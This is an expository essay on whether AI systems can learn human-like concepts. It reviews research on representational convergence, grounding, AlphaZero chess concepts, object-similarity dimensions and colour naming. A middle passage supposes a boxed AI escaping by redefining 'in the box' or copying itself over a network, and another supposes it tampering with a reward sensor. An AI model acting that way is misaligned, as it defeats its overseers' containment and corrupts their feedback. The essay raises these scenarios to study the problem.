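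Real observations are not so neatly matched. A picture of an eclipse contains details that no caption mentions, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. Still, Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours from language models as from how often colours occur together in pictures, and both resembled the arrangement that people perceive. Colours are an unusually simple case, but the result shows that text alone can carry some information about how things look.

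### Problems with the measurements

A wider network can seem more similar to others for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise as representations have more dimensions relative to the number of items tested, even if the representations are random. Deeper networks also have more chances of a high score, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two 30-layer models have 900 pairs.

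To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recalculated the best match each time, and found a threshold that random pairings rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(original score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the original score is below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues then rechecked whether better language models agree more with image models. When agreement was measured with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities at once, its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. When agreement was measured by neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

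Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question what it means for an image model and a language model to agree on an item's nearest neighbours when there are only 1,024 items to choose from. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other car, so both models choose it. In a collection of millions, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption naming the same make. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, still comparing 10 neighbours per item, the overlap between the two models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still about 12,000 times what chance would give, but the models agree on fewer than one neighbour in 100.

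A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, but pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Models of the same kind can therefore agree on fine detail, but image models and language models don't agree with each other at that level. When k was kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap between pictures and text stayed stable as the collection grew. So these models seem to share broad categories, such as cars, without arranging the members of each category in the same way.

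Longer captions did not remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving between 100 and 250 words. At that point, the correlation between the similarity tables of image and language models was 51–58% of the correlation between different image models. More capable language models may not close the gap either. When ability was measured by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models agreed with image models less than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by two tests of everyday language and text prediction, so the evidence of a plateau depends on the measure.

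You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the agreement isn't only local. They connected all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models had in common. This overlap also rose with model size after correction. When they required the lengths of the links to match as well, the trend weakened. They weighted each shared link by

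exp(−|log(length in one model / length in the other)| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 when τ = 1, but only 0.00007 when τ = 0.01, a setting they describe as moderate. The strict results therefore show that the distances differ, but not that they differ much.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reanalyse these disputes in *From Plato to Aristotle* and find that the measures require different degrees of agreement. About 88% of the shared links in the spanning trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbours. They also find that the correction for choosing the best layer can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When the researchers compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction.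 They conclude that nobody yet knows whether models are converging on the same overall arrangement. The evidence for shared broad categories is much stronger, since it holds up after the corrections and in the larger collections.

### Whose concepts the models share

Even strong agreement between models would not show that reality alone had produced it, because people wrote the training text, took most of the photographs and chose what to put in them. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough to explain why models share broad categories. To separate the influence of the world from that of people, researchers would need to train models on data that people had neither written nor selected, such as continuous recordings from randomly placed sensors.

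Even if this explanation is right, AI systems could still acquire human-like concepts, because a system that learns to predict captions has to learn the distinctions that caption writers make. But the explanation gives less reason to expect the same concepts in a system that learns mainly by acting in a simulation, or from measurements that people rarely describe. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that do many tasks well. They accept that a specialised system, such as one that predicts protein structure, may find shortcuts that have little to do with a general picture of reality.

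Models can also agree with one another without agreeing with people, as they would if they all made the same mistake about butterflies. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that inferring from the Platonic hypothesis that better models should resemble human brains more closely requires assuming that brains share the representation on which the models are converging. Even if the similarity tables of two models correlate at 0.9, and one of them correlates at 0.5 with a table of human judgments, the other model's correlation with the human table could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83.

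Huh and colleagues mention another reason models might resemble both one another and people. Developers often aim to mimic human reasoning, and they keep the designs that do well on tests people have chosen. This could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The concepts would then come partly from deliberate effort in choosing data, designs and tests.

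## The case against relying on copied human concepts

Kaj Sotala's 2015 paper on concept learning proposes copying human concepts, but it also contains some of the strongest objections to doing so. It acknowledges that human thought depends on having a body, that evolution has shaped it, and that concepts are partly social. An early abstract called these "possible complications". A reader commented on Sotala's post *My new paper* that the paper treats them as core problems, and Sotala agreed to change the wording. The abstract that MIRI published calls them "major challenges".

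An AI system has no human body, ancestry or upbringing, so it may lack much of what guides people's judgments in new cases.

### Bodies, instincts and conversation

People learn what a flower is partly by smelling and picking flowers. Researchers who study grounded cognition hold that concepts get their meaning from such experience. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, the influences they propose on concepts include features of a person's body, such as being left-handed, and constants of the environment, such as gravity.

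Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of people's concepts a system can learn without a body. They asked four language models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions that people had already rated. Seven dimensions were general, such as how exciting a word is, six concerned the senses, and five concerned movements of parts of the body. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less well than people agree with one another. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of the 28 comparisons on the general dimensions, 4 of the 24 on the senses, and 2 of the 20 on movement.

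The best model in that study, GPT-4, is now old, but *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on abstract concepts such as justice. Each model listed four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 words, as people had done in an earlier experiment. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer feelings and other internal states. The researchers correlated how often people and models gave each kind of answer to each word. The best model's average correlation was 0.38, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97, and larger models did not reliably do better.

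The same models did much better when they rated words directly on dimensions such as emotion and touch. The best model's agreement with people reached 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models agreed more. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing properties. So they can report much of what people associate with a word, but they don't produce the same associations unprompted. Lacking a body may not be the only reason for this gap, because Chlapanis and colleagues also found that models were somewhat closer to people before developers trained them to follow instructions.

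The best reply is that language and other data can partly make up for missing experience. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. Those people still had bodies and other senses, so the comparison with a language model is imperfect, but the models that had also learned from images matched people more closely on visual features. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes another study in which further training on some human ratings of sensation and movement substantially improved a model's ratings. Better ratings show that a model can predict what people report about a flower, but not that it would extend the concept to a new case as someone who had handled flowers would.

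Evolution also affects what people and other animals learn from the same evidence. In 1989 Michael Cook and Susan Mineka published experiments in which laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys watched edited videos of another monkey that seemed terrified of either a toy snake or artificial flowers. The monkeys watching learned to fear the snake but not the flowers. The videos gave equally good evidence that each was dangerous, so a learner without an evolved predisposition to fear snakes would have treated the two alike.

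Jacob Cannell, who views the cortex as a general-purpose learner, argued in the discussion under Sotala's *Concept Safety* that genes contain too little information to specify more than the brain's rough layout and the kinds of circuit it uses. If he is right, designers might need to copy only a few predispositions. They could also let a system learn the effects of these predispositions from what people write, since people write a great deal about being afraid of snakes. But neither method would work well for a predisposition that nobody has noticed or written about. The monkeys also show that even a simple bias can determine which category a learner forms.

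The social objection is that people keep changing their concepts together. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. Pluto had not changed, but a system with a perfect copy of the previous year's concept would have disagreed with astronomers. As Rane and colleagues mention, the word comes from the Greek for "wanderer", so its meaning had already changed long before. People also adjust their concepts in conversation. Two housemates may agree that a clean kitchen includes an empty dishwasher, and no collection of other people's judgments would contain that agreement.

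Rane and colleagues conclude that a system must keep adjusting its concepts as it talks with people, which answers the objection to a fixed copy. Retraining on recent text would be enough for public changes such as Pluto's reclassification, but the system would have to learn the housemates' agreement from the housemates.

### When a concept gains a dimension

Even a perfect copy of a human concept could fail once the system learns something people did not know when they formed the concept. Sotala called this the problem of alien concepts. Peter de Blanc had discussed a similar problem, which he called an "ontological crisis", in 2011.

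Imagine creatures who live on a flat surface and know only two dimensions, x and y. Someone has drawn a rectangle and forbidden everyone to enter it. Then the creatures discover height, z. Here are two of the rules that would fit everything they have learned so far:

rule 1: a point is forbidden if (x, y) is inside the rectangle

rule 2: a point is forbidden if (x, y) is inside the rectangle and z is less than h

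Under rule 1, the walls extend upward without limit. Under rule 2, there is a roof at height h, and anyone may pass above it. Both rules give the same answer for every point on the ground, so no number of examples from the ground can show which rule is right or what h should be. These creatures have the dimension they need, unlike the child who confused wasps with hoverflies, but they do not know how their old rule applies to it.

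They could choose the simplest rule, which here seems to be rule 1 because it has no h. But which rule is simplest depends on the terms a learner uses to describe the world, and a machine may not use human terms. The simplest rule may also be a bad one. Rule 1 is an old maxim of English and American lawyers, that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the heavens. Once there were aeroplanes, it would have made every flight a trespass on every property it crossed.

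In 1946 the US Supreme Court rejected the maxim in a case about a chicken farmer whose land lay under the approach to an airfield. It held that landowners own at least as much of the air above their land as they can use in connection with it. The court still found that the government had taken some of the farmer's property, because military aircraft had passed as low as 83 feet above the farm. In effect, the court chose rule 2, with an h that depends on why people want to own land.

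Sotala did not know how the courts had reached this answer, but guessed at similar reasons: high flights do landowners no harm, nobody could get permission from every owner along a route, and a ban would have been almost impossible to enforce before radar. Countries kept control of the air above them, though not of outer space. The same new dimension led to different boundaries for countries and landowners because they want different things from their territory.

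For AI, Sotala returns to the system that learns from examples to stay in a box. It formed its concept of being in the box from everyday physics. If it then learns quantum mechanics, in which location is no longer a basic, well-defined property, it may find a way out that its new concepts do not count as leaving. A more practical case would be a system that discovers it can send a copy of itself over a network while the original program stays in the box. The system's examples included no case where a program ran somewhere other than on the computer in the box, because until then the two locations had always been the same.

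### Judging new concepts by old values

Sotala proposes that concepts are tools for getting rewards, so a learner should group situations in which similar actions lead to similar rewards.

Sotala's example is a program DeepMind published in 2015, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. When it played Space Invaders, it represented some very different-looking screens similarly when their expected scores were similar. This fits the proposal, but the score was the program's only feedback. Sotala accepts that people also form concepts out of curiosity, or simply by noticing regularities.

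If concepts are tools, a learner can judge a changed concept by how well it serves the old values. A physicist who learns that location is not well defined does not conclude that it is safe to jump out of a sixth-floor window. The new theory has not changed what would happen at the bottom. The physicist uses quantum mechanics at work and everyday physics to stay alive, because each serves something they value. In the same way, Sotala hopes that the AI system would choose

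new rule = the rule whose results score highest on the old values

and so reject a definition of "in the box" that let it leave. The court's decision about aircraft fits this pattern, as it kept what mattered to landowners and gave up the rest.

Sotala presented this as a preliminary idea that was probably wrong, and had no rigorous version of it. One gap is that the old values may not distinguish the new possibilities. If the flat creatures' values depend only on x and y, then every height has the same value and the formula gives no basis for choosing between the two rules. The creatures can choose if they know why the rectangle is forbidden. For example, if it contains monsters that eat them, they can find out how high the monsters reach. A system that has learned only that leaving the box brings no reward lacks this information, so its designers would have to teach it what the box is for.

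The physicist also has a protection that a machine may lack. Hunger and pain do not depend on any theory of location, so no redefinition will make them go away. Designers could give a system something similar, such as a reward whenever a sensor reports that the system is in the box, but the system might then tamper with the sensor. Sotala therefore wants the rewards to depend on the system's model of the world as well as on its senses. This reduces the incentive to tamper, but it also makes the rewards depend on a model that new knowledge changes.

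A reader objected that designers would now have to state the right values in terms of a crude early picture of the world, and that those values would have to stay right as the system learned far more. Sotala agreed that this was a key problem. The approach also assumes that the system will act on the values it has learned, but it might understand a concept perfectly and still not act on it.

The alien-concepts problem is likely to be worse for concepts such as ownership or being confined, which depend on people's purposes as well as on physical regularities, than for concepts such as temperature and pressure. Temperature and pressure kept most of their practical meaning when physicists learned about molecules, as we would expect from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents.

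### Which people's concepts to copy

People also disagree about concepts, so designers would have to decide whose to copy. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) gives the example of the Korean word *jeong*, which means an attachment somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. Kim says a listener would need to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it fully. A system with only an English speaker's concepts could use the nearest English word, but it would sometimes apply it to the wrong relationships.

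Experiments have found measurable differences between speakers of different languages. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue. In 2007, Jonathan Winawer and colleagues reported that Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when the two had different Russian names. English speakers showed no such advantage.

These differences have limits. In 2003, Paul Kay and Terry Regier compared colour names in 110 languages of non-industrialized societies and found that the names tended to centre on similar colours. A system could also learn several sets of concepts and work out which one a person is using, as the observer of Alice had to work out what she knew about the building. That would be harder than copying one set, and the system would still need a way to act when two people's concepts led to different decisions.

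Human categories also carry prejudice. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan examined the lists of numbers that a program similar to word2vec had learned from web text to represent words. The names of flowers lay closer to pleasant words than the names of insects did, and first names common among white Americans lay closer to pleasant words than those common among Black Americans. Psychologists had already found both patterns in tests of people's automatic associations. The program learned the harmless preference and the racial bias by the same method, and reproducing either one would have raised its score for agreement with people.

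Nobody had tried to copy human prejudices in that case, so the objection applies at least as much to concepts that arise without special effort. Designers who choose which human judgments to copy can try to leave out the prejudiced ones, but other features, such as names or postcodes, may reintroduce the prejudice. Departing from human concepts is not safe either. Rane and colleagues describe an image classifier that labelled Black people as non-human primates, which they treat as a failure to share human concepts.

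### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

Perhaps the most ambitious objection is that some non-human concepts are better than human ones. Kim pictures human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, H and M. The part of M outside H contains knowledge that only machines have. Kim's example is the 37th move of a 2016 game of Go, with which the program AlphaGo surprised the commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol. If designers limited AI systems to H, they would lose such discoveries.

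Kim also argues that researchers deceive themselves when they assume that humans and machines share the same concepts. Many tools try to explain an image classifier's decision by highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered. In 2018, Kim and colleagues found that these highlights looked nearly the same after they replaced the network's learned connections with random ones, which made its predictions meaningless. People had thought the highlights explained the decisions because the highlighted shapes were familiar.

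Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be recovered accurately from its network, so human and machine concepts do overlap. But the overlap may shrink in a network's deeper layers, where the strongest play comes from. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper ones.

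Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that only the machine has. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, and looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfied

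v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

z⁺ is the network's activity at one step of the preferred line, and z⁻ is its activity at the same step of a rejected line. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, which measures how strongly the concept is present. At every step, the concept must therefore be at least as strong in the line AlphaZero chose as in the rejected one. As printed, the condition also allows a v of all zeros, so the search must in practice require some minimum difference. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.

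The researchers took positions from AlphaZero's games, using only those on which an earlier and a later version of the program disagreed about the best move. This produced many concepts, most of them useless. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version found the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Next they tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in the network's activity, using either AlphaZero's games or grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

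"New" here means that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, though a person may still have thought of it before. The researchers therefore tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first attempted about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

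| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. It later gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. Chess players usually count a queen as nine points and those two pieces as six together, so the trade looks bad. The points are a human low-dimensional representation that reduces each side's pieces to one number. They are a good guide in most positions, but here they would lead a player to reject a winning idea. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

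The improvement is modest evidence that people can learn machine concepts. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But with that mix of rises and falls, the standard error can hardly be below 0.3, so the result is less certain than it appears. The experiment also lacked a comparison group that studied other difficult puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players.

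The experiment counts against limiting AI systems to existing human concepts, but it also suggests a reply to the objection. If people can learn some of a machine's concepts, designers don't have to choose between a system that people understand and one that has knowledge they lack. Kim recommends teaching people these concepts so that they can discuss their values with machines in a larger shared vocabulary and be better prepared for unexpected behaviour. Rane and colleagues would welcome unfamiliar solutions in scientific discovery, but not in self-driving cars, where other people have to predict what the system will do.

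Learning the concepts was hard even under favourable conditions. The pupils were among the best players in history, yet they missed more than half of the final puzzles. Chess also has ratings that identify experts and a strong program that can mark their answers. Kim points out that even good doctors disagree, so in medicine it would be harder to decide who should learn a machine's concept and to check whether they had learned anything true.

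## How few dimensions human categories need

Concepts are easier to copy between people and machines if they use few dimensions and stay the same from one occasion to the next. The items in most laboratory experiments differ in only three or four features, so participants cannot use more than that. Everyday objects differ in countless ways, and researchers have to infer from people's behaviour how many of those differences matter.

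### Dimensions of everyday objects

The largest attempt uses the odd-one-out choices from the THINGS picture database. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, describe the method. It gives every object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and calculates the similarity of objects a and b by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results:

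S(a, b) = Σ x_k(a) × x_k(b)

The probability that a person picks c as the odd one out is then

P(c) = exp S(a, b) / [exp S(a, b) + exp S(a, c) + exp S(b, c)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "metal". A cat and a dog each score 2 on "animal" and 0 on "metal", and a candelabra scores 0 and 2. The cat and the dog have a similarity of 4 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, so the model predicts that 96% of people will pick the candelabra.

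Nobody tells the program what the dimensions are. It looks for the numbers that minimize

loss = −(sum of log P for the choices people made) + λ × (sum of all the numbers)

The second term is a penalty that favours short lists. If two dimensions always have the same values, and two objects have a 1 on both, those dimensions add 2 to the objects' similarity and 2 to each object's penalty. A single dimension with the value 1.41 adds the same similarity but only 1.41 to each object's penalty, so the program merges the two dimensions. A larger λ leaves fewer dimensions.

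Zheng and colleagues used 1.45 million choices about 1,854 objects. They started with 90 dimensions, chose the λ that best predicted held-out choices, and discarded the dimensions that had shrunk almost to zero. That left 49, most of which people can readily interpret, such as how colourful an object is or whether it is related to animals. A typical object scores above zero on only 14 of them.

The 49 dimensions predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets. The noise ceiling, or best possible score, was 67.3%, so the model came 89% of the way there from guessing. When the researchers ran the program 11 more times from different random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions. The dimensions themselves were less stable than their number, since only about 39 in any one run had a close match in another.

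Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, repeated the analysis with 4.70 million choices and found 66 dimensions. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as "green" from "plant-related". The 66 dimensions predicted choices no better than the earlier, smaller set, at 64.1% against 64.6%.

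The extra dimensions make little difference to the overall score because they seldom matter in a random triplet. If 20 of the 1,854 objects were desserts, only about one triplet in 3,000 would include two or more of them. A dimension for desserts would hardly affect the score, and the program would need a great many choices to detect it. The extra dimensions do help with finer comparisons. The larger dataset gave better predictions of similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles in seven of eight tests.

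The number of dimensions depends on the method as well as the amount of data. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, turned the 4.70 million choices into a table of similarities between pairs, hid part of the table, and kept the number of dimensions that best predicted the hidden part. This gave 35 dimensions, which did almost as well as the 66.

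| Analysis of THINGS | Choices | Dimensions | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1.45 million | 49 | 63.7% |
| Hebart and colleagues | 4.70 million | 66 | 64.1% |
| Mahner and colleagues | 4.70 million | 35 | 64.0% |

Mahner and colleagues warn that if a model has too many dimensions, the extra ones can fit noise and may still look meaningful. Ease of interpretation therefore does not show that a model has the right number of dimensions.

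The number also depends on what people are judging, so 66 is a reasonable summary of one very large experiment rather than a constant of the human mind. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports 36 dimensions for 600 photographs of materials, from over 1.8 million judgments. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that, for a sample of 128 THINGS objects, keeping 95% of the variation in the published model took 30 dimensions. Mahner and colleagues applied their method to other collections, including brain recordings and word associations, and found anywhere from 2 to 268 dimensions.

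It also summarizes only what people have in common. Different people agree on about 68% of triplets, but Hebart and colleagues found that the same person gives the same answer to a repeated triplet 86% of the time. The second figure may be too high, because people saw the repeated triplet after only 16 to 20 others and may have remembered their answer. Still, individuals seem to judge similarity in consistent ways that the shared dimensions miss. The THINGS results also don't show how many dimensions people use for abstract concepts such as fairness or well-being, because all the objects were concrete, though Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, thought it conceivable that the method would extend to such concepts.

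### Small projections of image networks

Another approach is to test how far the thousands of numbers that an image network computes can be reduced while still predicting human judgments. Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2023), in *Extracting Low-Dimensional Psychological Representations from Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a network that represents each picture with 4,096 numbers. They had six sets of 120 pictures, and about ten people had rated the similarity of each pair within a set from 0 to 10. For each set, they trained a layer to combine the 4,096 numbers into a much shorter list, so that multiplying two pictures' lists entry by entry and adding the results would predict the pair's rating.

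The table shows R², the share of the variation in people's ratings that the predictions account for, for the three sets where the method worked best. The last column shows the results of an earlier method that kept all 4,096 numbers and learned a weight for each.

| Pictures | Short list | R², short list | R², 64 dimensions | R², all 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
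| Mixed objects | 6 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Vehicles | 16 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The researchers chose the length of the short lists by eye, at the point where adding dimensions began to help less. Six dimensions capture most of what the network can predict about animals, but not all of it. For fruits, vegetables and furniture, R² was at most 0.36 even with all the numbers. The network evidently lacks much of what people use to compare two fruits, so these results cannot show how many dimensions people need.

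Jha and colleagues also studied categorization using 10,000 small photographs. About 50 people had sorted each photograph into one of ten categories, such as cat, ship or truck. The researchers combined the 512 numbers a different network used to represent each photograph into a shorter list, which they gave to prototype and exemplar models. With eight dimensions, the models predicted people's answers about as well as with all 512.

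This is less surprising than it sounds, because there were only ten categories. The averages of ten categories never need more than nine dimensions, just as two points always lie on a line and three on a flat surface. A harder test used 100 categories that were more varied, though it measured the network's accuracy and not its agreement with people. The network was right 81.1% of the time with eight dimensions and 86.7% with 512, and it needed about 64 to match the accuracy it had with 512.

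The compactness may also be specific to pictures. When the researchers predicted the similarity of words from word2vec's 300-dimensional vectors, the predictions kept improving until the researchers had used at least 50 to 100 dimensions.

Hong and Wang (2025), in *A Rational Model of Dimension-reduced Human Categorization*, tested a different kind of compact category on the same photographs. Their model stores each category's average member and one principal component, the direction in which its members vary most. Suppose apples vary a lot in redness but little in size. On scales from 0 to 10, the average apple has a redness of 5 and a size of 6, and the average plum has a redness of 9 and a size of 3. A very red apple, at 9 and 6, is 4 units from the average apple but only 3 from the average plum, so a simple prototype model would call it a plum. If both categories are instead lines that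 run along the redness scale, the apple lies on the apple line and 3 units from the plum line.

The researchers compared how often each model chose the correct category, how often its second choice matched people's second most common answer, and how well its ranking of the ten categories matched people's.

| Model | Correct category | Second choice matches | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | 60% | 33% | 0.40 |
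| Average only | 91% | 27% | 0.42 |
| Average and one component | 88% | 49% | 0.77 |
| Average and two components | 86% | 49% | 0.76 |

Using one component per category made the model slightly less accurate but much more like people, and a second added nothing. The comparison with exemplar models, which store examples, is probably unfair, because Hong and Wang trained their models on the correct labels, whereas Jha and colleagues fitted theirs to people's answers and found exemplar models almost as good as prototype models. The model still uses more than one dimension overall, since each of the ten categories has its own direction, and every direction and average is a list of 512 numbers from the network.

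### Colour names as compression

A category system can also be compact because it has few categories. Colour is the best-studied case. Three numbers are enough to describe how a colour looks to most people, but people can distinguish far more colours than they have everyday names for. In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed that languages compress colours into words efficiently. They used the information bottleneck, a method for finding the best compromise between a short description and an informative one. The best set of colour names is the one that minimizes

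complexity − β × accuracy

Complexity is how much information a word carries about the exact colour the speaker had in mind. Accuracy is how much information it gives the listener about the colour the speaker saw. Both are measured in bits, and β is the weight given to accuracy. This trade-off formalises Rosch's two aims for a category system, maximum information and least effort.

Suppose one language has two colour words, with a complexity of 1 bit and an accuracy of 0.9 bits, and another has eight, with a complexity of 3 bits and an accuracy of 2 bits. Each language's score is its complexity minus β times its accuracy, and a lower score is better. If β is 1.5, the scores are 1 − 1.35 = −0.35 for two words and 3 − 3 = 0 for eight, so two words are better. If β is 2, the scores are −0.8 and −1, so eight words are better.

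Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the best possible systems with the colour names of English and of the 110 languages in Kay and Regier's study. The real languages came close to the best compromise, and small differences in β accounted for much of the variation between them. The theory also correctly predicts that categories have blurred boundaries and that speakers name some areas of colour inconsistently. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy human categories, because a few numbers describing human colour vision and a single value of β would reproduce much of a language's colour vocabulary.

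However, a system can communicate well without having human categories. Colour categories in human languages are typically convex, meaning that any colour between two greens is also green. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of neural networks on people's colour names, then rewarded them for communicating successfully. One network named a colour and the other had to pick it out of three. The networks succeeded about as often as people do, but their categories developed gaps and odd shapes. The categories became more convex when each speaker had to communicate with many listeners, which makes private conventions harder to establish. The networks paid no penalty for complexity, so this isn't a test of Zaslavsky's theory, but it suggests that the shape of human categories depends partly on having to talk to many people.

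Having few categories is different from using few dimensions. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained image networks to sort photographs into only eight broad groups. These networks matched the THINGS similarity judgments better than networks of the same design trained on 1,000 categories. Keeping only the main dimensions of a 1,000-category network did not have the same effect when tested against brain recordings. Learning a few broad categories had therefore reorganized the representation as well as simplifying it.

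### Similarity that changes with context

A small set of dimensions would be of limited use if people judged similarity differently on every occasion. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972, as Murphy and Medin did later, that similarity means little until one says which features count. At an airport, an onlooker may group suitcases by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and passengers by owner, and none of these groupings is the true one.

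In one of Tversky's experiments, changing the alternatives changed people's similarity judgments. He asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. Poland and Hungary were both communist, which drew attention to politics, whereas Sweden and Norway drew attention to geography. If each pair of countries had a fixed similarity and people chose in proportion to it, replacing Poland would not have changed the ratio of Sweden choices to Hungary choices.

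Similarity also depends on context in the odd-one-out task. As Zheng and colleagues point out, people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. Given a lipstick and a rock, they could pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. The THINGS model nevertheless gives each pair a single similarity score, which is in effect an average over many contexts.

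Goals can create new categories. In 1983 Lawrence Barsalou described what he called ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a fire, which might include children, pets, jewellery and photo albums. These have little in common apart from the goal, yet people judge some to be better examples than others, as they do with birds and furniture. Barsalou later found that typicality in goal-based categories depends on how close a member comes to an ideal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is having no calories, so the best examples are those with the fewest. Family resemblance, which predicts typicality well for birds, did not predict it in these categories.

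*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* measures how much context could matter for image models. People saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each answer into six triplets, each with the two chosen pictures and one of the six left over. The leftover picture counted as the odd one out, and the central picture as the context. One triplet was a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context pairs the two vehicles and leaves out the dog, but people leave out the canoe when the central picture is a deer.

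In the context-sensitive model, the central picture determines which directions in the network's representation count. The table gives the model's accuracy for three networks that an earlier project, with some of the same researchers, had adjusted to match human judgments. The middle column is for a version that was also trained on the new data but did not use the central picture.

| Network | Before training | Trained without context | Trained with context |
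|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added about nine percentage points, far more than further training without it. But the way the researchers built the triplets probably exaggerates the effect. People had compared each picture only with the central one, so the "odd one out" was a picture they had found less like the deer. A model could learn to pick that picture without any change in how similar the dog, the canoe and the cart are to one another. The researchers acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen pictures resemble each other, which the original task did not require. Tversky's experiment is better evidence that context changes similarity, though it was much smaller.

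### What shifting attention can and cannot explain

Defenders of a fixed space can reply that the dimensions stay the same and only the attention weights change. In the THINGS model, this would mean adding a weight to each dimension:

S(a, b) = Σ w_k × x_k(a) × x_k(b)

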